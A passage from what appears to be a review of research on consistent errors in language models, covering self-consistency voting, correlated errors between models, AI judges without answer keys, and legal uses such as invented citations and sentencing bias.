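In 942 of the 1,213 consistent errors, or 77.7%, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Consistent errors made up 48% of all errors on the introductory exam for financial analysts, 58% on the next level of that exam and 83% on FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial tables.

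Zhang and colleagues also report that raising the consistency threshold barely helps. Consistent errors made up 7.2% of all observations with a threshold of 0.5 and 5.05% with a threshold of 1. They take this as evidence that the errors are a stable property of the models, but the small drop is partly a result of how they score consistency. For multiple-choice questions, their usual formula is 1 minus the ratio of the answers' entropy to its maximum. If three of four answers match, the score is 0.59, which is the highest possible unless all four match. Any threshold from 0.6 to 1 therefore requires four identical answers. The 271 consistent errors without identical answers presumably come from observations scored another way.

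The observations are also less varied than their number suggests. They come from at most 800 different questions, and a question that a model reliably gets wrong can add a consistent error for every type of change. The study is good evidence of how errors divide on these questions, but the division could be quite different on others.

### When agreement hardly separates right from wrong

In the finance data, consistent answers were much safer than inconsistent ones, but Ding found a much smaller difference on harder questions. Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had collected from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. They sampled 50 answers to each question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers.

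For each question, Ding compared the most common answer with the answer key. The table shows how often at least 80% of the samples for a GPQA question gave the same answer, and how often the most common answer was wrong.

| Model | Results with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason in writing | 59% | 28% | 42% |
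| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% |

GPT-4.1, the largest model, agreed with itself most often, but its agreement was the least reliable sign of a correct answer. Accepting only its high-agreement answers would have reduced the error rate from 52% to 48%, and those answers would still have included about 71% of all the model's errors. Mini was slightly more accurate on the same questions, and the same filter would have reduced its error rate from 48% to 36%.

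Ding describes agreement as a conditional proxy for correctness, meaning that its value depends on the model, the questions and the purpose. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer was positive for every model and question set, but ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. Agreement was more useful for reducing the number of samples. A rule that stopped sampling once the answers agreed used an average of 20 samples instead of 50, with the same error rate of about 60%. The rule worked because early agreement is good evidence of the majority answer after 50 samples, even when that answer is wrong.

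The data have several weaknesses. The course members wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the dates or the exact versions of the models. Some GPQA questions appear to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key. Given the limited number of questions, the 48% error rate could be anywhere from 40% to 56%. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with recorded model versions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did (89% against 82% on average), although both models were right 48% of the time. The sample was too small to confirm that agreement was a weaker sign of correctness for the larger model.

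GPT-4.1 is also an old model and does not reason at length before answering. Ding made a smaller check with newer Claude models, using ten samples on each of 48 questions. On 88% of the questions, at least 80% of Claude Opus 4.7's samples gave the same answer, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% were wrong. With so few questions, the difference between the two models may be due to chance, but even 20% is far too high for an auditor to accept agreement as proof that an answer is correct.

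### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

Models differ in size, training data and much else, so comparing them can't show why some repeat their mistakes more than others. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by comparing Qwen3's answers when it writes out its reasoning first with its answers when it doesn't. The model uses the same learned parameters in both cases. Althoubi tested two sizes of Qwen3 on five sets of problems, with eight samples for each problem.

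Althoubi measured the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem are identical. If a model gives n wrong answers, and nₐ of them are the answer a, this chance is the sum of nₐ(nₐ − 1) over the distinct wrong answers, divided by n(n − 1). For example, if six of eight answers are wrong, and four of those are 12 and two are 15, the chance is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or about 0.47.

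| Problems | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on. Reasoning also made the model more accurate, so the problems it still got wrong were a different and probably harder set, which might have explained the increase. Althoubi therefore looked only at problems where the model made at least two errors in each mode. The increase remained in all nine comparisons with enough problems. The tenth, for the larger model on AMC, had only seven such problems, so its increase from 0.16 to 0.59 is not reliable.

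Majority voting should work less well when the wrong answers are the same. Suppose three of eight samples are right. If the five wrong answers are all different, the right answer wins with three votes to one for each of the others. If the five are identical, the right answer loses by five votes to three. The pattern of wrong answers doesn't matter when at least five samples are right, because the right answer wins anyway, or when none are, because it can't win.

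Reasoning also reduced the share of problems where the pattern could matter, those with at most three right samples out of eight, from an average of 37% to 14%. On those problems, voting chose the right answer 14% of the time for models that didn't reason and 10% for models that did, a difference that could be due to chance. These two figures also include four models from other families. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples achieved about a quarter of the available improvement in accuracy for both groups of models. The greater overlap between errors therefore did little overall to reduce the benefit of voting.

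Agreement also remained a good detector of errors in this study, although reasoning weakened it slightly. For the smaller Qwen3 model, agreement's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on MATH-500 and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other four sets. These scores are far higher than Tan and colleagues' results for consistent errors because this study's scores cover all errors, including the many that vary.

Weighting the votes by other signs of confidence did not help. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five sets of problems, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a simple majority vote. Almost all the weighted votes produced the same winner as the simple vote. In the smaller Qwen3 model, a higher probability for the final answer was a sign that it was right when the model answered without reasoning, but a sign of error when it reasoned first. Althoubi suggests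 that the reasoning has already settled on an answer by the time the model writes it, so the probability mainly measures how firmly it has settled.

### Guesses and stable misconceptions

Changing the prompt in ways that shouldn't matter helps to separate a model's guesses from its stable answers. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) use the term "prompt multiplicity" for cases where different versions of a prompt produce similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. They tested 16 older models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, on multiple-choice questions. For Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they shuffled the answer options 20 times. For TruthfulQA, a set built around popular misconceptions, they put the six worked examples at the start of the prompt in 50 different orders.

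Average accuracy hid most of the changes in individual answers. A version of Llama 2 got about 35% of the Med-HALT questions right whatever the order of the options, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point. But it changed its answer to about 60% of the questions at least once. A version of Llama 3 with almost the same accuracy changed its answer to only 31%.

Ganesh and colleagues called a question stable if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt had at least an 80% chance of producing the same answer. Most errors on TruthfulQA were stable. Med-HALT had far more errors that changed with the order of the options, which suggests guessing. Unstable right answers count as guesses too, since another version of the prompt might have produced a wrong one. The models were right on about 25–30% of the questions in these two sets, but reliably right on only 15–20%.

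In one of the stable errors, Llama 3 consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement. The correct answer is Claudette Colvin, who refused nine months earlier but is much less famous. On Med-HALT, the unstable answers were often numbers, and the model switched between several values. An auditor could expose the changing numbers by shuffling the options, but would need to know the history of the bus protests to notice the error about Parks.

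Ganesh and colleagues conclude that detectors based on a model's uncertainty measure consistency, not correctness. Their strongest evidence comes from TruthfulQA, where the average scores of four detectors differed significantly between stable and unstable answers, but none differed significantly between right and wrong answers. On Med-HALT, three of the four did distinguish right from wrong. We should expect this if many of the medical errors are guesses, because then wrong answers are also less stable.

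Sampling more answers can identify a guess, but correcting a misconception takes outside information. When Ganesh and colleagues gave models relevant passages from Wikipedia, many wrong answers became reliably right. Many other stable errors became unstable, because different paraphrases of a question retrieved different passages. The model was still often wrong on those questions, but a consistency test could now detect the errors.

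Their test of stability is fairly weak for TruthfulQA because they reordered the examples but didn't reword the question. Some of the errors they call stable might have changed if the question had been paraphrased.

### Why a model repeats a wrong answer

Researchers have proposed several causes, but most of the evidence is indirect. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, but they tested neither. The high share of stable errors on TruthfulQA fits the first explanation, because the benchmark's questions target false claims that are common online. Ganesh and colleagues searched the web for the sources of particular errors and found plausible ones, such as the fame of Rosa Parks, but they didn't trace any error to the training data. A much stronger test would be to remove or correct the suspected documents and retrain the model.

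A fixed preference for one wrong answer explains most of the agreement among wrong answers in Ding's data. Using some of the runs, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, estimated how often GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions gave each wrong answer to a question. They then simulated independent samples with those frequencies and compared the result with a run they had held back. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement among wrong answers on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. Differences between runs, such as the course members' different prompts, could account for the rest. In a controlled test of five other models, fixed preferences explained nearly all of the agreement. This supports the earlier comparison with questioning one witness repeatedly, but it doesn't show where the model's bias comes from.

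On multiple-choice questions, some of the repetition comes from the position of the options. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions and found that GPT-4.1 and mini chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, though with so few questions the true fall could be much smaller. Its majority answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions. A model that answers B fifty times may therefore choose different content when the options are reordered.

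The position of the options can't be the main cause of consistent errors in general. In the finance study, 136 of these errors remained the same wrong answer every time the options were reordered, and FinQA, which has no options, had the highest share of consistent errors. Althoubi argues that position can't explain the effect of reasoning either, because the model's parameters and the options were the same in both modes. That argument isn't conclusive, since reasoning could change how much an option's position influences the answer. The results on mathematics problems are better evidence because those problems have no options.

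Later training, which turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant, could also make wrong answers more consistent. Ding suggests that it concentrates probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), over 68% of one class of confident errors in models trained this way persisted through ten samples. Among answers that the models gave with at least 95% probability, sample agreement had an AUROC of only 0.54 for one model and 0.52 for another. These errors are stable, but showing that the training made them so requires comparing the same model before and after it. Ganesh and colleagues give one such comparison, on a question about treating a pregnant woman for Lyme disease. The raw Llama 3 model changed its answer when they shuffled the options, while the trained version always chose tetracycline, which carries known risks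 in pregnancy.

Of these causes, reasoning has the best experimental support, because Althoubi switched it on and off while keeping everything else the same. It can't be the original source of the repeated errors, since the model already gave the same wrong answer repeatedly on many problems without it. Reasoning probably strengthens preferences that the model already has, though the experiment doesn't show how.

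Some consistent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong and the model reliably gives the right answer, a study will count that answer as a consistent error. Among 46 GPQA questions, Ding found six that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got wrong. On one of them, the keyed answer is B and all four models chose D. The models may share a misconception, or the key may be wrong. Faulty keys matter most when models are very accurate. In the finance study, for example, if 1% of the keys for the 20,792 consistent answers were wrong and the models were right in those cases, faulty keys would account for about 200 of the 1,213 consistent errors.

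## Using the same model or another model as the checker

Sampling a model again can't expose a mistake that it makes every time, so developers often add a checker. The checker may be the same model in another role, as when a coding agent reviews its own patch, or a model from another company. Either one catches an error only if it doesn't make the same error itself.

### The same model as writer and judge

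Mancoridis and Hitzig had models write something with a stated property and then judge what they had written. They used 12 kinds of test on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and covered 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and drug interactions. When they ran 200 individual tests five times each, an average of 92% of the runs matched the most common result, so most of the disagreement between a model's writing and its judgment was not random.

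They then looked at medicine, where they could compare this kind of consistency with real errors. They used realistic patient cases in which physicians had confirmed that an AI model's answer was a mistake. For each of 440 combinations of a model and a medical concept, they measured how often the model repeated the known mistakes, how consistent it was on the concept, and how well it answered exam questions about that concept.

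Models that gave more consistent answers also repeated more of the mistakes. In a regression that controlled for exam accuracy, the coefficient on consistency was 1.116. A model whose consistency score was 0.1 higher therefore had about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake, which would raise a 50% chance to about 53%.

This result rests on only ten models. Mancoridis and Hitzig got a p-value of 0.036 after accounting for correlation between results from the same model or on the same concept. With so few models, that method tends to give p-values that are too low, and a common correction (a t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom) would give about 0.07. The control for medical knowledge is also weak, because the models averaged 90% on the exam questions, which left little room for their scores to differ.

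The link was no longer clear among concepts within the same model. The coefficient fell to 0.147, which could easily be chance (p = 0.66), though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate link. A hospital that already uses one model therefore has no good reason to think that the concepts on which the model is most consistent are either the safest or the most dangerous.

A tendency to say yes could explain much of the difference between models. In many of the tests, the consistent reply is to confirm that the output has the required property, so a model that approves almost anything gets a high score. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they could not fully separate this tendency from a steady grasp of the concept, and their results give some reason to suspect it. The link became much weaker when they left out the test of whether a model will write and then endorse a correct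 answer with incomplete reasoning. Leaving out any other test made little difference. A model that accepts incomplete reasoning might also give a patient broadly sensible advice but omit the symptoms that call for urgent care, which was a common mistake in the medical cases.

The list of mistakes contains errors that AI models had already made and physicians had confirmed, and it covers some concepts much better than others. A model similar to the ones that made those errors could therefore do badly on the list without being more dangerous overall. The study is a good reason not to choose a medical model for its self-agreement, but it doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it less safe.

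### Programs by 27 authors

Using a second author seems clearly better than self-review. Software engineers first proposed N-version programming, or voting among independently written programs, in 1978. Its high cost largely confined it to safety-critical systems, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are trying it again now that language models can write extra versions cheaply.

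The method relies on the versions failing independently. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, independence means that both fail on only one input in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with students at two American universities. The students wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

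Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet on some inputs, eight programs failed together. If each program had failed independently on 1% of inputs, a higher rate than any of them had, the chance of eight failing together even once in a million tests would have been less than 1 in 5,000.

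The likely explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately still make mistakes in the same places. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts were hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

A second version can still usefully raise an alarm. The Airbus A310 controlled its wing flaps and slats with two different programs, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. The crew could then land safely using backup procedures, without having to work out in flight which program was wrong.

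### How similar are different models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random wrong answers.

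Models from the same developer or with the same basic design had more errors in common, but models from different companies can also share errors. Neither Google nor the company Writer had announced any connection between their models, yet when a model from each was wrong on the same question, the two chose the same option 99.87% of the time, so an auditor would have learned almost nothing by using one to check the other.

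Part of this overlap comes from the questions, since exam writers try to make some wrong options tempting. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 ten-option questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong option. The actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%, and on some questions all 37 models chose the same wrong option. The answer key could be wrong for some of those questions.

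Simply counting how often two models agree can be misleading, because accurate models agree on all the questions they both get right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore compare the observed agreement with what two independent models of the same accuracy would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

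Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.4. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. If the trend has continued, second opinions from other models have become less independent while errors have become harder for people to spot.

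More recent results are similar. In the 2026 study *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model had the right answer. The best single model scored 90.5%, which is a demanding comparison because nobody could have known which model was best without an answer key. Still, adding voters clearly didn't make up for the errors they shared.

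Shared errors can even make a vote favour the wrong answer. Suppose three judges answer a yes/no question, with both answers equally likely beforehand. Two are right 80% of the time and answer yes, and the third is right 90% of the time and answers no. If all three are independent, the odds of yes are 4 × 4 to 9, a probability of 64%. But if the first two always give the same answer, the second adds no information, and the odds are 4 to 9, or 31%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* gives a more extreme three-judge case, in which wrongly assuming independence makes the opposite answer seem nearly certain.

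### Do consistent errors recur in another model?

Two studies covered in the previous section seem to disagree about whether a second model can catch consistent errors. Tan and colleagues report that when Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. They conclude that such errors rarely overlap. But Zhang and colleagues found 159 cases in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong, compared with 45 expected by chance, and conclude that a second model will not detect these errors.

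The two results measure overlap differently, and a small overlap can still be well above chance. Suppose two models each make 50 consistent errors on 1,000 questions. By chance, they would share an average of 2.5 errors. Five shared errors would be only 10% of each model's errors but twice the number expected by chance. Tan and colleagues don't give a chance figure, so their 9.6% doesn't show that the two models' errors are independent.

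Zhang and colleagues' comparison also appears to mix two kinds of error. They looked at 4,264 cases, each a question with one type of change, such as reordered options. An expected 45 shared errors is about 1% of these, which is what two models would produce if each were wrong about 10% of the time. That is close to the models' overall error rate of 8.7%. Consistent errors made up only 5.2% of all observations, and

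0.052 × 0.052 × 4,264 ≈ 12

So the 45 almost certainly refers to errors of every kind. The models shared 282 of those, about six times the number expected by chance. They shared 159 consistent errors, about 13 times the roughly 12 expected by chance, so Zhang and colleagues' figure of 3.5 times is too low. However, as with the study's other counts, several of the 159 cases can come from one question.

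The two results do partly conflict. If the overall rate applies to these cases, each model made about 220 consistent errors, and roughly two-thirds of them were shared, far more than 9.6%. Tan and colleagues required both models to give the same wrong answer to an open question, while Zhang and colleagues seem to have required only that both were consistently wrong. Llama 3.1 70B is also much larger than the Qwen model and could probably answer many of the questions that Qwen couldn't. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are closer in ability, and any mistakes in the answer key would count against both of them. How much a second model helps depends on the pair and the questions, so an auditor has to measure it on cases with known answers.

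### Reading a second model's internal activity

Tan and colleagues used a second model without asking for its opinion. They gave it the question and the first model's answer, and trained another probe, or error classifier, on its internal activity. They then combined its score with that of the first model's own probe:

error score = (1 − λ) × score from first model + λ × score from second model

The weight λ ranges from 0 to 1 and was set to the value that worked best on a separate set of labelled answers. The second model processes each answer only once, which takes much less compute than generating ten or twenty more answers to compare.

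Adding the second model raised the AUROC on consistent errors in all eight combinations of four models and two question sets. The average gain was about 0.06, or about 0.08 when the probes were trained on one question set and tested on the other. For example, the AUROC for Qwen2.5 14B on trivia questions rose from 0.85 to 0.93.

In one comparison, the gain from adding a second model depended more on that model's size than on its different blind spots. On Qwen2.5 7B's answers to science questions, the first model's probe alone scored 0.83. Adding a small Llama model raised this to 0.85, and an equally small Qwen model raised it to 0.84. Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.88, but reading Llama 3.1 70B alone already gave 0.87. When the second model was the largest Qwen model, the best weight was 1, which ignores the first model completely. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from consulting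 a stronger model, which isn't possible when auditing the strongest model available.

### AI judges without an answer key

Most people who use a second model as a judge ask it whether an answer is right. The score then depends on what the judge believes is correct, including its mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested the simplest version of this method, in which an answer is marked correct if it matches the judge's own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones.

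An example shows why. Suppose a judge answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right where the judge is right | 55 | 78 |
| Right where the judge is wrong | 5 | 12 |
| Gives the same wrong answer as the judge | 9 | 5 |
| **True score** | **60** | **90** |
| **Score from the judge** | **64** | **83** |

The judge marks mistakes it shares with the models as correct, and marks their correct answers wrong where the judge itself is mistaken. This raises the weaker model's score overall and lowers the stronger one's, so a 30-point gap between them shrinks to 19 points.

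Judges that mark free-text answers have a similar bias. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). A judge can therefore be biased even when it doesn't mark its own answers.

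*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge can mark answers to questions it can't answer itself. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions with corrected solutions. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the three reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges.

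The table shows how well each judge agreed with the experts on whether a single answer was right. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Could answer: no solution | Could answer: with expert solution | Couldn't answer: no solution | Couldn't answer: with expert solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
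| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without an expert's solution, four of the five judges agreed with the experts far better on questions they had answered correctly themselves than on questions they had got wrong. The fifth, Yi, judged both kinds poorly. None of the five did much better than chance on the questions they had got wrong. Each verdict was already the majority of five samples, so the judges' errors were mostly not random. Seeing an expert's solution helped every judge, and helped most on questions the judge couldn't answer.

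Asking the judge to write its own solution first can make its judgments worse. When GPT-4o had to choose the better of two answers to a question it couldn't solve, its kappa was 0.30 when it judged without a solution and 0.16 when it wrote its own first. The wrong solution gave it a reason to prefer answers that repeated its mistake.

These judges are now old. Current models could answer many more of the questions, so they are unreliable judges in fewer cases, but an auditor without an answer key still can't tell which cases those are. This matters less when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku, because a judge that can't solve the puzzle may still be able to confirm a solution.

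Experts may not have to write every solution themselves. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average kappa was 0.46 with no solution, 0.61 with solutions that GPT-4o wrote and people verified, and 0.69 with human-written solutions. People still need to check the model's solutions, because deliberately wrong solutions lowered kappa to 0.21, and unchecked ones are often wrong. Krumdick and colleagues took their 40 extra questions from a popular benchmark that supplied solutions written by GPT-4, and found that 15 of those solutions had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning.

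## Legal judgements

Auditors can check a system's answers against expert answers when the experts agree. But even senior judges disagree on some legal questions, so an auditor may have no accepted answer to use. Courts also have a legal duty to treat like cases alike, so a contradiction between judgements can be unjust in itself as well as a sign of error.

Suppose the law allows two to four years in prison for an offence. Neither a two-year sentence nor a four-year sentence is an error by itself. But a court that gives two years to one offender and four to another, with no relevant difference between them, treats the second unfairly. This inconsistency is a fault, though it can't be used to calculate a minimum error rate, because that calculation assumes that only one answer can be right.

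Deciding even a single case arbitrarily is a fault. The Virginia Supreme Court removed a judge, James Shull, who had settled a child custody dispute with a coin toss. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) compares language models with Shull, because a model can favour different parties when given exactly the same case twice.

### Bail and human rights

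Fluri and colleagues tested whether a worse criminal record could lead to a better outcome. They took 1,560 suspects from data that the news organisation ProPublica collected to investigate bias in COMPAS, a system for predicting reoffending. For each suspect, they made ten variants with a clearly better or worse record by switching the current charge between a misdemeanour and a felony or changing the number of earlier crimes. They left everything else the same.

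In 78 of the 1,560 cases (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo denied a suspect bail but granted it when the same suspect had a worse record. In one example, the suspect got bail only after the researchers added a felony. The model was much more consistent on bail than on forecasts, probably because each file contained only a few facts. Fluri and colleagues note that having few facts makes it easier for a model to apply a simple rule, which may be consistent without being legally correct.

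Their other legal test used an older kind of language model, trained to predict whether the facts of a case showed a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. They paraphrased one fact in each of 500 cases. When they chose the fact at random, the prediction changed only where the model had put the probability of a violation close to 50%. When they chose the fact that the model weighted most heavily, half of the "no violation" predictions changed to "violation", while only 7% changed the other way. The European Court of Human Rights had already ruled on these cases, so an auditor could also have checked the predictions against its judgments.

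### Three layers of a legal answer

Suppose an AI system drafts an argument that a court should hear an appeal. The draft cites an earlier case, calculates that the appeal met the filing deadline, and argues that the trial judge acted unreasonably. The citation, the calculation, and the argument about the judge each need a different kind of check.

| Part of the answer | Ground truth | What consistency tests add |
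|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact: the cited case exists and supports the point | Court records and legal databases | A cheap warning before anyone looks the case up |
| Settled rule: the appeal met the deadline | The accepted reading of the rule, applied to the facts by an expert | They find erratic application, but can miss a misread rule |
| Contested judgement: the trial judge acted unreasonably | At most a court's ruling, which other judges may dispute | They find arbitrary treatment, even where no answer is clearly right |

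### Invented cases

Lawyers and people representing themselves keep filing documents that cite cases an AI system made up. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a public tracker has recorded 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, more than half of them (1,264) from 2026.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 citations in the legal databases CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as invented if the case didn't exist, or if its name and its reference belonged to different cases. The rate of invented citations fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These figures leave out real cases that a model cites for points they don't support.

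Newer results vary widely between models. *NitiBench+* (2026) checked 33 models' citations of Thai statutes against the text of the laws. The best models almost never invented a section, even from memory. GLM 5.3 Flash invented sections in 14.9% of its citations, and a version with extra legal training in 11.1%. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented no sections or almost none.

Consistency is a poor substitute for looking a case up. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) had no answer key for some questions, such as what legal principle a case had established, so they asked each one twice and had GPT-4 look for contradictions. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of the answers about legal principles against Westlaw. Only 42 of the 300 were right, while 115 were consistent, so at least 73 of the consistent answers (63%) were wrong. The models date from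 2023 or earlier, and the sample deliberately favoured consistent answers, so the percentage doesn't carry over to current systems.

Dahl and colleagues treat the contradiction rate as a lower bound on the error rate. For individual answers, the lower bound is only half the contradiction rate, because a contradiction between two answers proves only that at least one of them is wrong. The 185 contradictions in the 300 checked cases therefore prove an error rate of at least 31%. Checking against Westlaw showed a rate of 86%.

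Looking cases up can also produce errors. Liu and colleagues also tested models as citation checkers, on real briefs in which they had planted errors. When they invented a citation, they changed every mention in the brief to match, so that a checker couldn't find it by comparing mentions. The briefs included 132 correct citations that were missing from CourtListener, a free database. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. With search tools, GPT-5 found 83% of the misstated rulings but only 53% of the wrong page references, partly because page numbers are often available only in paid databases.

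### A rule misread the same way every time

Suppose the law gives a losing party 30 calendar days to appeal, but a system reads this as 30 working days, or 42 calendar days. Of 1,000 appeals, 900 arrive within 30 days, 60 arrive between day 31 and day 42, and 40 arrive later. The system accepts 960 and rejects 40, so all 60 of its errors are late appeals that it accepted.

Rewording the file or changing the parties' names doesn't change the system's decisions. Filing later never improves the outcome of an appeal, and everyone who files on day 35 gets the same result. The system treats like cases alike, but it misapplies the law in 60 of them. A lawyer who compared one day-35 appeal with the rule would find the mistake. A consistency test could find it only if the system read the rule correctly elsewhere, for instance when asked directly how to count the days.

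Consistency tests can miss a biased factor in the same way. If a system adds three months to the sentence of every defendant from a rural area, rewording the case won't reveal the bias. Neither will comparing two rural defendants with the same offence and record, since both get the extra three months. Changing only where the defendant lives would reveal it, but the tester must first decide that this is legally irrelevant, which logic can't settle. If testers wrongly accept a factor as relevant, their like-cases tests will pass a system that counts it against defendants.

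Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, tested 65 factors that should not affect a sentence, such as the defendant's sex and the judge's age. They made 177,100 versions of case facts from 1,100 Chinese court documents and gave them to 16 models. On average, changing one of these factors changed the sentence in more than 15% of documents. But models whose sentences changed less often tended to show a statistically significant bias on more factors (p = 0.013). This may be partly because random variation in the less consistent models made their steady biases harder to detect. Even so, someone who chose the most consistent of these models could easily have picked one of the most biased.

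Using the courts' real sentences as ground truth wouldn't have solved the problem, because they show what courts did, which may differ from what the law required. The models that came closest to those sentences also showed more bias, and Hu and colleagues report that the models' biases tended to match those earlier studies had found in real courts.

### Questions that divide judges and readers

To find hard questions, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model changed the names and summarised the facts and each side's best arguments. The researchers then asked each of three other models 20 times who should win each case, using settings that minimised randomness.

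| Model | Questions on which the answer varied | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Claude 3.5 was by far the most stable, but it agreed with the courts no more often than GPT-4o did. The published margins of error, about one percentage point, are calculated as if the 20 answers to each question were independent evidence. With 500 different cases, the margin is closer to four points, so none of the models did clearly better or worse than a coin toss.

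A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed because the weight given to each argument changed from one run to the next. In a dispute over commercial speech, for instance, some answers held that a restriction was no broader than necessary and others held that it was too broad. *Caveat Lector* (2024) notes that several answers may be viable when a question allows more than one legal approach. The inconsistency still matters to the parties, because the same party could lose on one run and win on the next.

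Disputes about the meaning of a word can offer a better standard for checking answers than other legal disputes, because US judges often ask how ordinary readers would understand a text, and researchers can ask some of those readers. One federal judge, Kevin Newsom, instead asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" means, in a case about whether a contractor's insurance covered installing a trampoline. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that asking this way assumes there is one correct answer.

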